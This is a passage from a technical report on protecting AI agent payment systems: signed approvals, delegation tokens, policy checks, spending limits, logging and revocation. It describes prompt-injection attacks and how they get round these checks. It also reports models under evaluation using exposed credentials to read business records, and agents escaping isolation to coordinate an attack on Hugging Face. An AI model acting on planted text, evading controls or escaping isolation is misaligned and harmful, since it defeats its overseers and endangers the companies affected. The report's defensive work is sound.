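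1. The agent proposes an operation, which specifies the payee's account, the amount, an expiry time and how many times the payment may run.
2. The custodian issues a random value that works only once.
3. The approver's own device displays the operation. If the approver agrees, a passkey or security key signs a code computed from the operation and the random value. The same step releases a key that the custodian needs to unlock the payment credential.
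4. The custodian computes the code again from the operation it has received. If the signature matches, it makes the payment.

The code in steps 3 and 4 is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where o is the operation, r is the random value, the label is a fixed text that marks the code's purpose, and ‖ means that the parts are joined together. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different operations with the same fingerprint.

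Suppose the approver agrees to pay $48,000 to account A. If the agent then changes the payee to account B, or the amount to $480,000, H(o) changes, β changes with it, and the custodian rejects the signature. Resending the approved order also fails, because the custodian has already used up r. Zhou and Zhang describe another problem, in which a queued action outlives the conditions under which someone approved it. The expiry time partly addresses this, since an approval that expires after an hour can't release a payment the following week.

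The operation has to contain the account number itself. If it contains only the supplier's name, and the payment system looks up the account when it pays, an attacker can edit the supplier's record after the approval and redirect the money with a valid signature. Yu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the operation to include every detail that affects what the credential is used for. SUDP does not replace the phone call, however, because if the attacker edits the record before the approval, the device correctly displays the attacker's account number, and an approver who has no other source will probably sign.

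Requiring a security-key signature does help against a stolen login session. An attacker who has the approver's session but not the key can ask the agent to propose payments, but cannot sign them. The attacker also cannot quietly register a new key, because that requires a signature from an existing one. The real approver would see an unexpected request on their device and have to refuse it, so the approval rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment are relevant here too.

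The protection fails if the attacker controls the approver's device. Malicious software could display a payment of $480 to a familiar supplier while sending the security key an operation for $480,000. The approver would touch the key, and the signature would be valid for the larger payment. The proof by Yu and colleagues explicitly assumes that the display shows the operation faithfully and that nobody else can use the signing key. Requiring a second approver with a separate device and key for large payments would force the attacker to compromise both approvers' devices. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is making a payment could also copy the credential.

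In a test with a simulated security key, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to each request. The larger burden is the approver's time, which Yu and colleagues leave to later work to measure. To reduce the number of prompts, they let the approver sign either one list of several payments, which fixes every payee and amount, or a standing approval that works repeatedly until it expires. If a standing approval covers any supplier on file up to $5,000, anyone who controls the agent can choose the supplier, the amount and the number of payments within those terms until it expires.

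## Access controls that limit what the AI tool can do

Whoever controls an agent can use every right it has, so a company can limit the damage by limiting those rights. The limits on an agent's payment apply in a fixed order. The company issues rights to the agent, the agent passes some of them to sub-agents, and a policy enforcement point then checks the payment itself, the running total and the origin of the payee's details. These controls limit the damage from a misled agent much better than the damage from a hijacked employee account. If a financial controller has the right to request a payment, a check that works correctly will also approve the request when an attacker makes it from the controller's account.

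### Issuing rights

Ibrahim and Li propose giving every agent its own identity and letting it act only under a user's delegation, so that it never poses as the user. The company can then switch off the tool without locking out the employee. But a separate identity does not by itself limit what the agent can do. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, each agent makes all its calls under a role, but Surapani and colleagues point out that the role does not identify the human the agent is working for. A service that receives only the role cannot check the action against that person's rights.

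Administrators can also require their own approval before an outside application receives an OAuth token, which Vercel apparently did not do. If companies grant fewer tokens with narrower permissions, an attacker who steals a supplier's stored tokens gains less access. The requirement helps little with an application like Drift, which companies connected on purpose and would probably have approved.

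Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, allows finer control than ordinary scopes by letting an application request permission for one transaction and specify its details. The payment system and the AI tool must still interpret each field the same way.

Just-in-time access goes further by issuing a right only when the agent proposes an action that needs it. The agent needs a credential to ask for one, so Surapani and colleagues propose using two. The first proves which program the agent is but gives it no right to act. When the agent proposes a payment, for example, the system checks the user, the company's rules and the payment's details, then issues a second, short-lived credential for that payment. The Model Context Protocol has included a partial version of just-in-time access since its July 2026 revision. An agent starts with narrow scopes, and a server that needs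 a wider one returns an error that prompts the agent to request it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing just-in-time rights. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, team chat and office work. The benchmark gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent will read, and counts both successful attacks and completed tasks. In one version of the test, a language model read only the user's request and listed the functions and values the task would need, and the list then stayed fixed. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 2.5%, with no significant loss of completed tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the 39.9% is high by current standards.

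The test covers only planted text. The list comes from the user's request, so an attacker who has hijacked the user's account also controls what goes on it.

The rights a task needs also depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes approved records on the company's own machines, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. A system that grants exactly what the second plan needs has still granted too much if the first would have done the job. They would have the agent look for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

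A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has already granted. The agent would ask for more only if it found no such plan.

### Passing rights on to other agents

A sub-agent that receives an ordinary token receives everything the token allows. In credentials that let a holder add restrictions, a chain of signatures prevents anyone further down from removing them. In a design called the macaroon, the service that issues the token computes a signature s₀ from a secret key. Each holder who adds a restriction computes a new signature from the previous one:

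s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2)

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The last agent receives both restrictions and s₂, the code computed with s₁ as the key and the second restriction as the message. It can add a third restriction, but it can't remove the second without s₁, which it never received. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and enforce every restriction.

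Suppose the controller asks a main agent to settle the week's invoices. The main agent gives the printing supplier's invoice to a finance sub-agent, which starts another agent to read it. The token loses rights at both steps:

| Holder | Actions | Suppliers | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Read invoices, send payments | All confirmed suppliers | $50,000 | 6 pm |
| Finance sub-agent | Read invoices, send payments | Printing supplier | $5,000 | 3 pm |
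| Invoice reader | Read invoices | Printing supplier | $0 | 2 pm |

Text planted in the invoice first reaches the invoice reader, an agent that can't pay anyone. If that agent repeats the text in its report, the text may also mislead the finance sub-agent, but the attacker can cause at most a $5,000 payment to the printing supplier.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a general formula for this narrowing. A scope S consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted actions A, the permitted classes of data D and the forbidden combinations of actions X. When a principal with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the agent receives

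S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits the prohibitions from both. Software outside the agents calculates the result. Muruaga ran 99 scripted delegation chains of two to eight steps through the system, which was supposed to refuse most of them, and all 99 gave the expected result. Narrowing a scope took a median of 0.015 milliseconds. The results show that the program follows its design, but no live agent took part, so the test did not measure how often agents complete their tasks.

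A spending limit is harder to pass on than a list of permitted actions, because spending uses it up. In *AIP* (2026), a design for delegation tokens, each token's budget is a ceiling for that token alone, and the program that verifies the token does not track what the holder has spent. A main agent with $5,000 could issue ten tokens for $5,000 each, and all ten would be valid unless another component added them up. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, avoids this by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from the main agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The developers have since fixed this.

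Restrictions can also be lost when a system turns a policy into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the resulting credential reads only "send mail". The mail service can verify the credential and still send the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the credential must allow only what the policy allows, and a company has to check this whenever it connects a new service.

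Narrowing the permissions on tokens limits the damage from a compromised sub-agent. It doesn't help when the attacker controls the main agent or the controller's account, because delegation starts there.

### Checking each action outside the model

A company can put a policy enforcement point in several places, and each has a weakness. A check close to the model can take the conversation and task into account, but an agent can bypass it by finding another route to the target system, such as a payment system. A check inside the payment system can't be bypassed this way, but it often receives only a credential and an order. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, in which early checks remove obviously irrelevant actions and the last check confirms the final operation.

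Progent is a check between the agent and the functions it calls. Each of its rules names one function, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the values the agent enters. For the controller's company, a rule might be:

```
ALLOW send_payment
WHEN  amount <= 50,000
AND   payee_account IN accounts_confirmed_by_phone
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no "allow" rule, and "forbid" rules take precedence over "allow" rules. If the agent tries to send $48,000 to an unconfirmed account, the payment system never receives the order. The agent gets an error message with the reason, so it can continue with the rest of its work.

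A company can write fixed rules that apply to every task, and a language model adds rules for each specific task. The fixed rules take priority, so an attacker who hijacks the controller's account can influence the task's rules by typing a request but cannot use them to undo a company-wide prohibition. The controller must also be unable to edit the list of confirmed accounts, or the attacker could add an account to it.

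The rules may need to change during a task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The language model then proposes new rules, and planted text might mislead it. Progent therefore compares the old rules P with the new rules P′ using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement always holds. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that P allows. If

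A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new rules allow nothing extra and take effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve them. In the AgentDojo test, 6% of the updates needed approval.

With these updates, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, a test with ten other scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used functions with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. These results understate the protection, because the experiment automatically approved every request for wider rules.

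When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved about a quarter of harmful requests even with the best screen, so a company should expect some attacks to succeed despite human review.

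Progent assumes the user is honest and is designed for cases where the AI tool has been misled. It doesn't cover attacks that stay within the rights the task needs, or false statements in the tool's written answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The rule above also allows a $48,000 payment to a confirmed account to be repeated a minute later, and writing the rule more carefully can't fix this.

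### Limits across several actions

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. In one day, it makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Checking each purchase separately, however accurately, would not catch the violation.

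*APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, blocks a request before it settles if

spent today + new amount > daily budget.

Suppose the controller's tool has a limit of $50,000 per payment and a cumulative limit of $200,000 a day. An attacker who wants $240,000 splits it into five payments:

| Payment | Amount | Check on each payment | Total if paid | Check on the day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
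| 1 | $48,000 | Pass | $48,000 | Pass |
| 2 | $48,000 | Pass | $96,000 | Pass |
| 3 | $48,000 | Pass | $144,000 | Pass |
| 4 | $48,000 | Pass | $192,000 | Pass |
| 5 | $48,000 | Pass | $240,000 | Fail |

A cumulative limit caps the loss but does not prevent the fraud, so the attacker still gets $192,000. The cap works whether the attacker has misled the tool or hijacked the controller, which is true of few other controls in this section. A company that normally pays $60,000 a day could set the limit much lower, but the limit would then delay some genuine payments on busy days.

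The total has to include money that an agent may already have spent. *TrustBound* (2026) makes each task claim its allowance before work starts. If a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget and the company then withdraws its permission, the $300 remains reserved because a booking may be under way. Retries cause a related problem. A payment service can recognise a repeated order if it has the same identifier as the original. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may plan again after a request times out, and the retry might look like a new order because the agent has split the payment or used another function.

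A limit can also fail when a total is checked too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. An agent reads documents showing $210,000, and the check correctly passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the check is not repeated, so the customer gets an automatic quote despite $285,000 in losses. In another example, a case with three or more exceptions needs a human decision. An agent finds four, but later steps reclassify or merge three of them for plausible reasons, so the final check counts only one. Kurady and colleagues recommend recalculating such figures from the original records just before the decision takes effect.

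Some combinations of actions are dangerous even when there are no amounts to add up. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak a document by using both rights. In Muruaga's system, a gateway outside the model records the types of action an agent has taken in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair. An attacker could get around a forbidden pair by having the agent copy the document into a new file and send it through an internal channel, so the company can also forbid longer sequences.

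To guard against a misled tool, the controller's company might forbid its tool to both change a supplier's bank details and pay a supplier in the same session. But an attacker who has hijacked the controller's account can get around this rule by changing the details by hand, so that the tool's history contains only a payment. The attacker can also have the tool make the change today and the payment tomorrow, because the history restarts with each session. Muruaga lists attacks split across sessions as a known limitation. A better check for payments would use the history of the supplier's record, including every change by any person or tool.

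Muruaga tested the system on 609 combinations of task and attack. In each, an agent made one legitimate call on an AgentDojo task, and then the experiment inserted the attacker's call, as if the attacker controlled the model completely. The results therefore did not depend on whether planted text could fool the model. The controls reduced the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from between 75% and 100%, depending on the scenario, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's task.

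The controls reduced the share of tasks completed by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of task and attack. The loss was 8.6 points when a simulated human approved the actions that required it. In the banking scenario, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with approvals. The checks took negligible computing time, with 99% finishing within 0.24 milliseconds.

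Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the company has listed, for every such outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires, and if the gateway decides on one action at a time. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, none of the 544 attempted data thefts succeeded with a complete list, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed one pair. The complete list still let through 60.4% of another 510 attacks, in which a single permitted action caused the harm.

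These tests provide little evidence on whether session history is better than well-written rules for each call. Muruaga also ran Progent with hand-written rules on AgentDojo, and it too stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks. The case for keeping a history therefore rests mainly on attacks like the five payments, which no rule for single calls can catch.

### Tracking where the payee came from

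Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but a message from someone else tells the agent to use a different account. Checking the function or the amount would miss the fraud because both match the genuine payment. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking and prevent it by checking where each sensitive value came from. The user's request permits one payment, with the recipient taken from that bill. A payment fails if its recipient comes from any other text, and a second attempt at the same payment also fails.

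A language model turns the user's request into these permissions before it processes any untrusted text, and ordinary software then checks each call. If the task needs something the plan left out, a separate model can review the request and add a permission.

ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% in the AgentDojo test with Qwen3-max, while the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell by 2.0 percentage points. Its running-time overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL, an earlier and stricter design. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot call functions. An interpreter labels every value with its origin and applies the company's policies before each call.

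Strictly tracking data flow can make an agent much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL with its policies switched on completed only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, because the restrictions made many of them impossible. The paper's own system, which also tracks data flow, completed roughly twice as many.

Looser tracking also lets some attacks through. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted text that supplies false facts instead of instructions. Of these attacks, 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL's normal policies, and none succeeded against a strict version that also tracks indirect influence. Under the normal policies, for example, an email might not be allowed to supply an account number, but it can still affect which of two confirmed suppliers the agent pays by claiming that one payment is overdue.

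Some systems try to stay both safe and useful by giving a blocked agent another way to continue. *APPA* (2026) lets the agent continue in an isolated branch or by a route that company policy permits. It reports that no attacks succeeded against it in tests where attacks on unprotected and deliberately permissive agents succeeded 40.0% to 69.2% of the time.

The controller's company should accept a payee's account number only from its confirmed supplier record. If the rule also accepts a number from the invoice the user named, a forged invoice will pass because its number comes from a permitted source. Limiting the source to the supplier record prevents text in an email from changing the payee, however convincing it is. Someone who has hijacked an account that can edit the record can still enter a false number, and data-origin tracking will not catch it because the number comes from the permitted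 source. The phone call to the supplier protects against this.

### What existing controls leave uncovered

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for controlling what agents may do. They also rated Bedrock Agents and a Model Context Protocol server protected by OAuth 2.1, both of which companies can deploy today.

| Requirement | What it demands | MCP server with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
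|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every action leads back to a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The delegated rights are written down and bounded | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing | No agent passes on more than it received | None | None |
| Limits on accumulation | Permitted actions stay within the task when taken together | None | None |
| Limits in time | Rights end when the task does | Substantial | Substantial |
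| Enforcement | An independent check can refuse each action | Substantial | Substantial |
| Audit | Nobody can secretly alter the records | Partial | Substantial |

They also considered an illustrative workflow in which agents from two companies cooperate without a shared login service or shared logs, and it meets none of the seven. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on specifications and product documentation. A rating of "substantial" can also hide gaps. For example, credentials on both platforms expire after a set time, but neither platform withdraws them when the user cancels the task.

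Narrowing a token's permissions is a weak control mainly because companies haven't adopted the available designs. Tokens that support narrowing exist and work as intended within a single system, but problems arise when a token reaches a service that can't interpret its restrictions.

Limits on accumulation are a deeper problem, and none of the ten families of mechanism in the survey rates above "partial" on them. A daily payment limit needs only addition, but the requirement also covers information, which can't be added up in the same way. A personal assistant that may read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts can work out relationships that none of these sources reveals alone. A series of steps can also expose information even if each one looks reasonable. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a phone number from a protected source and a later agent writes it into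 calendar notes, where other people may see it.

Muruaga's forbidden combinations partly address this, since they can stop an agent from reading confidential data and then sending anything outside the company. But they can't distinguish an agent that reads the three salary records its task requires from one that reads three thousand. A cap on the number of records would help, although a few records may be enough to do serious harm. Surapani and colleagues think a full solution will need a new kind of authorization that checks the whole workflow against the task.

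Not every company needs all seven at once. For a single agent with a fixed set of functions inside one company, they would start with attribution and enforcement, then add audit records. The other four become more urgent once agents delegate to one another or work across companies.

### The cost in failed tasks and upkeep

As models get better at ignoring planted text, these controls offer less benefit but still interfere with legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted actions on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two current models. The attack failed against both models even without the gateway, so although the gateway blocked seven calls prompted by the planted text, it prevented no fraud. When there was no attack, it reduced task completion from 100% to 80%. These figures are rough, with only 20 cases per condition. Adaptive attackers still succeeded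 in many coding scenarios in Anthropic's tests, so the models' resistance to this one attack doesn't mean that rules have become unnecessary.

The lost tasks in that test came from a single legitimate payment, which the gateway blocked because the payee was new. A benchmark counts this as a failure, but a company that phones suppliers before paying them for the first time would want the tool to stop there. For that company, part of the measured loss in completed tasks is a delay it would have chosen anyway.

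Crude rules reduce the agent's usefulness much more. In *CT0* (2026), 16 of 64 attacks succeeded without a guard, and a fixed filter that searches for suspicious patterns stopped them all. But with the filter, the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, down from 42. A security model that reasoned about each case preserved more of the agent's usefulness. It let 2 of 64 attacks succeed, and the agent completed 22 of 32 ordinary tasks, one fewer than without a guard. The two successful attacks are a reason to combine such a model with a few firm rules for payments.

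If the controller's tool handles 1,000 tasks a month, Muruaga's loss of 8.6 percentage points would leave employees with 86 more tasks to finish themselves. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 14 hours of work a month, or 23 hours at the stricter setting's loss of 13.9 points. Many companies would accept this for a tool that can send $200,000 a day, but few would for one that only drafts meeting notes. Muruaga measured the loss during attacks, so it may be different when there is no attack.

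Writing and maintaining the rules also takes work. Muruaga needed three to nine forbidden pairs for each kind of workplace, and up to eight longer sequences. The number depends on how many outcomes the company wants to prevent, so it doesn't grow with every new function. A security team can manage a list that short, but the InjecAgent result shows that one omission can have serious consequences. In a similar case in APPA's tests, a policy that didn't check the path from the agent's memory to the user let 103 of 150 attacks through.

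Rules can also become outdated without anyone changing them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a function that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The old rule still allows the function, even though the company never approved the forwarding. They suggest that each function come with a description of the data it can read and send, the recipients, and the changes it can make. The enforcement point would compare these descriptions with the company's policy, and someone would have to keep them accurate, as well as the rules.

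Companies can avoid much of this effort by being strict only where mistakes would do serious harm. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrowly scoped tokens and logging for low-risk reading, a check at the server for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from the person or policy in charge for payments, deletions and changes to permissions. The agent then rarely fails at routine work, and the company can focus on keeping a few payment and administration rules correct.

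## Monitoring, attribution and cutting off access

A daily payment limit slows an attacker who has the controller's account but does not end the attack. The company still has to notice the attack, work out which accounts and tools the attacker controls, and withdraw all of that access.

### What an ordinary log leaves out

With on-behalf-of access, a service records the user whose rights the tool is using. Suppose a payment system's log contains the line "14:15, controller, payment request, $48,000, accepted". Five different events would produce this same line. The controller may have entered the request by hand or asked the AI tool to do it. Text planted in an invoice may have misled the tool. An attacker with the controller's session may have told the tool to make the request or entered it directly.

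A tool that acts under its own identity leaves the opposite gap. The log records the tool's account, but any employee who can direct the tool may have initiated the payment. Surapani and colleagues propose describing each action by its full chain of principals, the operation, its target and details, the delegated scope, the session, and evidence of where the content came from.

In the example below, an attacker has hijacked the controller's account and used the payment tool, which approves and sends payments through its own account.

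| Field | Entry for the suspicious payment | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Controller's account, in a session opened at 14:02 on an unfamiliar device | Identifies the session to end |
| Tool | Payment agent, own account, settings unchanged for two months | Makes an edited tool less likely |
| Delegation | Controller's grant to the agent: suppliers on file, up to $50,000 each, until 18:00 | Identifies the right to withdraw |
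| Request | Pay the printing supplier's March invoice, received at 14:15 | Can be compared with the action |
| Source of the instruction | Typed in the controller's session. The account number came from the supplier record, which the same session edited at 14:09 | Separates a hijacked person from a misled tool |
| Action | $48,000 to an account ending in 7731, at 14:16 | Identifies the money to recall |
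| Approval | Payment agent, at 14:16, with no human approver | Reveals that one account completed the process |

If planted text had caused the payment, the source field would list an email or an invoice. This field is the hardest to fill in because the model's explanation is unreliable once an attacker has misled it, so software around the model has to record what the agent read. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for groups of agents. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the system assumes it used all of them, so the field may list twenty documents when only one mattered.

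Even a complete record identifies only the session, so someone still has to phone the controller to ask whether they sent the request. If malware on the controller's own computer had sent it, the first row would still have shown a familiar device.

The company also has to keep the records long enough. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to defending against automated attacks, recommends keeping sign-in and administrative logs for at least 90 days. Ninety days would have been too short in the Drift case. The attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March 2025, and the thefts stopped on 20 August, when a 90-day log would have gone back only to 22 May.

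### Signals that need both histories

A login from a new device, followed ten minutes later by the employee's first request to an AI tool for a list of pending transfers, probably deserves an alarm. Neither event does on its own, since employees buy new phones and ask AI tools about payments. To see the connection, the company has to join the employee's history with the tool's. A shared session or request number is a more reliable way to do this than matching by name and time, because a tool may be serving the real employee and an attacker under the same name at once.

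| Signal | In the person's history | In the tool's history | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New login, then unusual requests | Sign-in from a new device | First request to list pending transfers | A new laptop at the end of the quarter |
| Bank-detail change, then an approval | Edit to a supplier's account number | Approval of a payment to that supplier the same day | The supplier changed banks |
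| New mailbox rule | Rule that hides security alerts or finance replies | The tool created the rule | An employee tidying the inbox |
| New OAuth grant | Consent to an outside application | Bulk reading by that application soon afterwards | An employee trying a product |
| Edit to the tool's settings | Administrator's sign-in at an odd hour | Held payments go to a new approver | Planned maintenance |

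In Barracuda's demonstration, Copilot created the mailbox rule on the attackers' orders. A log that records only the user would show the employee as its creator, so the rule is a good test of whether a company has joined its logs.

Monitoring only new OAuth grants can miss an attacker who uses an existing one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents that its developer released for security testing, added their own credentials to existing OAuth applications. The company therefore also needs an alert for new credentials on existing applications.

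A bank-detail change paired with an approval matters because the payment itself may look normal, as it did in the Indian payment frauds.

Speed alone is not a reliable sign of an attack run by AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as signs of such an attack, but a company's own agent also works fast and retries failed requests. A burst of activity under the controller's name is therefore much more suspicious if the tool's log has no task for the controller at that time.

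### Detection and false alarms

*ADR* (2026) presents a detection system for AI tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. On its own benchmark, the system detected 67% of attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. Other methods raised up to 40 false alarms on the same tasks, or about 15%. At that rate, a company whose tools carry out 1,000 harmless tasks a day would get about 154 false alarms. With only 260 tasks tested, the system's own true rate could still be as high as 1.1% (at the 95% confidence level), or about 11 false alarms a day at the same company.

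*ADR* reports a deliberate choice to accept missed attacks in order to avoid false alarms, since each alarm can start an expensive investigation. Its figures do not include a detection rate for a hijacked employee account that makes ordinary-looking requests to a tool. The only evidence for the five combined signals in the table comes from vendors' claims, such as Barracuda's statement that its own products would catch the attack it scripted.

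In October 2026, CERT-In reported that AI developers had disclosed several cases in which their models, while under evaluation, used exposed credentials to read business records at Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed the access.

A company can tolerate more false alarms if the response to each is mild, such as holding one payment for ten minutes. A false alarm that locks the finance department out of its accounts on payday is a serious failure.

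### The order of cutting off access

Once the company has good reason to believe that an attacker controls the account, speed matters more than a complete diagnosis. If staff have to take the steps by hand, a sensible order is:

1. Stop pending actions. The payment system holds every queued payment and scheduled change that came from the account or the tool. This comes first because a queued payment can leave while someone is still looking for the right administrator.
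2. Suspend the tool, so that it accepts no new requests and starts no new sub-agents. The attacker can still work by hand.
3. End the user's sessions in every application. Blocking new sign-ins may leave existing sessions open, the FBI warns.
4. Revoke refresh tokens, along with API keys and any credentials the attacker added. Otherwise the attacker may get back in.
5. Disable sub-agents. Some have credentials of their own that the first four steps did not touch.
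6. Reverse changes to approvers and records. The approvers come first, because an approver whom the attacker appointed could otherwise approve further changes.

Someone should copy the sign-in and administrative logs during this work, before newer entries overwrite them. If the attack began with a breach at the tool's maker, as it did with Drift, the third and fourth steps apply to everyone who connected an account.

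Resetting an employee's password does very little to cut off an attacker's access. It may not end open sessions or cancel refresh tokens, and it does not remove the attacker's mailbox rules or any OAuth grants the attacker approved. The AI tool's own account never used the employee's password, so the reset does not affect it. The FBI suggests testing the cutoff by opening a session with a practice account, cutting off that account, and checking that the session ends while other users can keep working.

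The last step, cleanup, has to be complete before anyone turns the tool back on. If the supplier's record still contains the attacker's account number, the next legitimate payment request will send money to that account. CERT-In found that victims who cleaned up incompletely were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

### Agents that keep running after a stop

The stop button in an agent's own software may not stop pending actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software frameworks that developers use to build agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled or had timed out. In LangGraph, resuming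 a paused run could repeat an action from before the pause, so a payment agent could pay twice.

When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, an action went through despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the problem did not appear because the models made changes one at a time, although planted text could trigger it. Khan concludes that the stop has to work outside the framework. In the proposed design, every action must pass a gate that holds it during a pause, drops it after a rejection and refuses it after a cancellation. The gate blocked every failure found in the tests and added about one millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that reaches the payment system by another route.

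Zhou and Zhang also note that a delegated agent may continue after the agent above it has changed plans. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an operator cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process end. The operator is right about all three, but a remote service has already accepted a message from the task, and another worker picks it up and completes the action.

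The proposed remedy is a fence at every service that can complete a protected action. From a fixed point in its own log, the service refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. In a small test without real providers, a scheduled action still took effect in three runs without fences. Fences blocked it in two other runs and in tests of a restart and an outdated process. The system must also account for messages between services, since a service may report an empty outbox just before it sends something. If a service cannot confirm that it has stopped, the protocol returns "indeterminate", which a company should take to mean that the attacker may still have access.

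Some of those services belong to other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, stresses that a company can act alone only on agents it governs. The company should therefore find out in advance whom to call at a supplier and what their contract requires.

Agents that have read false information can also cause harm, even if nobody has hijacked them. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home service in which an assistant switched a lamp according to a corrupted schedule, while a separate, unaffected agent controlled two other devices. When a late alert arrived, seven wrong lamp commands had taken effect and 13 more could still be prevented. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands prevented all 13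 but also stopped the unaffected agent. Tracing which tasks had read the schedule and stopping only those prevented all 13 and let the unaffected agent complete all ten of its commands.

A false account number in a supplier's record could spread in the same way, from an agent that matches invoices to one that schedules payments. The method depends on an alert that identifies the right source and on software that monitors every exchange between agents. It does not cover agents that evade the monitoring.

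Zhan and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to stop AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be isolated, but they used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but this did not remove the conditions that had let the agents communicate. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

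### Withdrawing one delegation and keeping the others

Disabling every sub-agent is safe but disruptive, because several people may depend on the same one. For example, the controller and the payroll manager may each have authorised a shared finance agent that directs a payment sub-agent. If the company withdraws the controller's delegation and everything below it, payroll stops too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing authority only from agents that have no other valid source of it. They draw the delegations as a graph G, in which each arrow e passes authority from one principal to another. Reach(G) is the set of all agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain of arrows. Withdrawing e should remove authority from exactly

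T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". In the example, both agents can still be reached through the payroll manager after the controller's arrow is gone, so T is empty and both keep working. They should no longer do anything for the controller.

In replays of workflows built with LangGraph, this rule kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where it had another valid authorisation, whereas withdrawing everything below the delegation shut it down every time. A third approach, which followed delegations only within one organisation, missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation.

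When a company withdraws several delegations at once, their effects must be calculated together. If it withdraws both the controller's and the payroll manager's delegations to the finance agent, the agent should lose its authority. But a system that checks each delegation separately treats the other as still in place, so it leaves the agent's authority intact. In random delegation graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of sampled cases.

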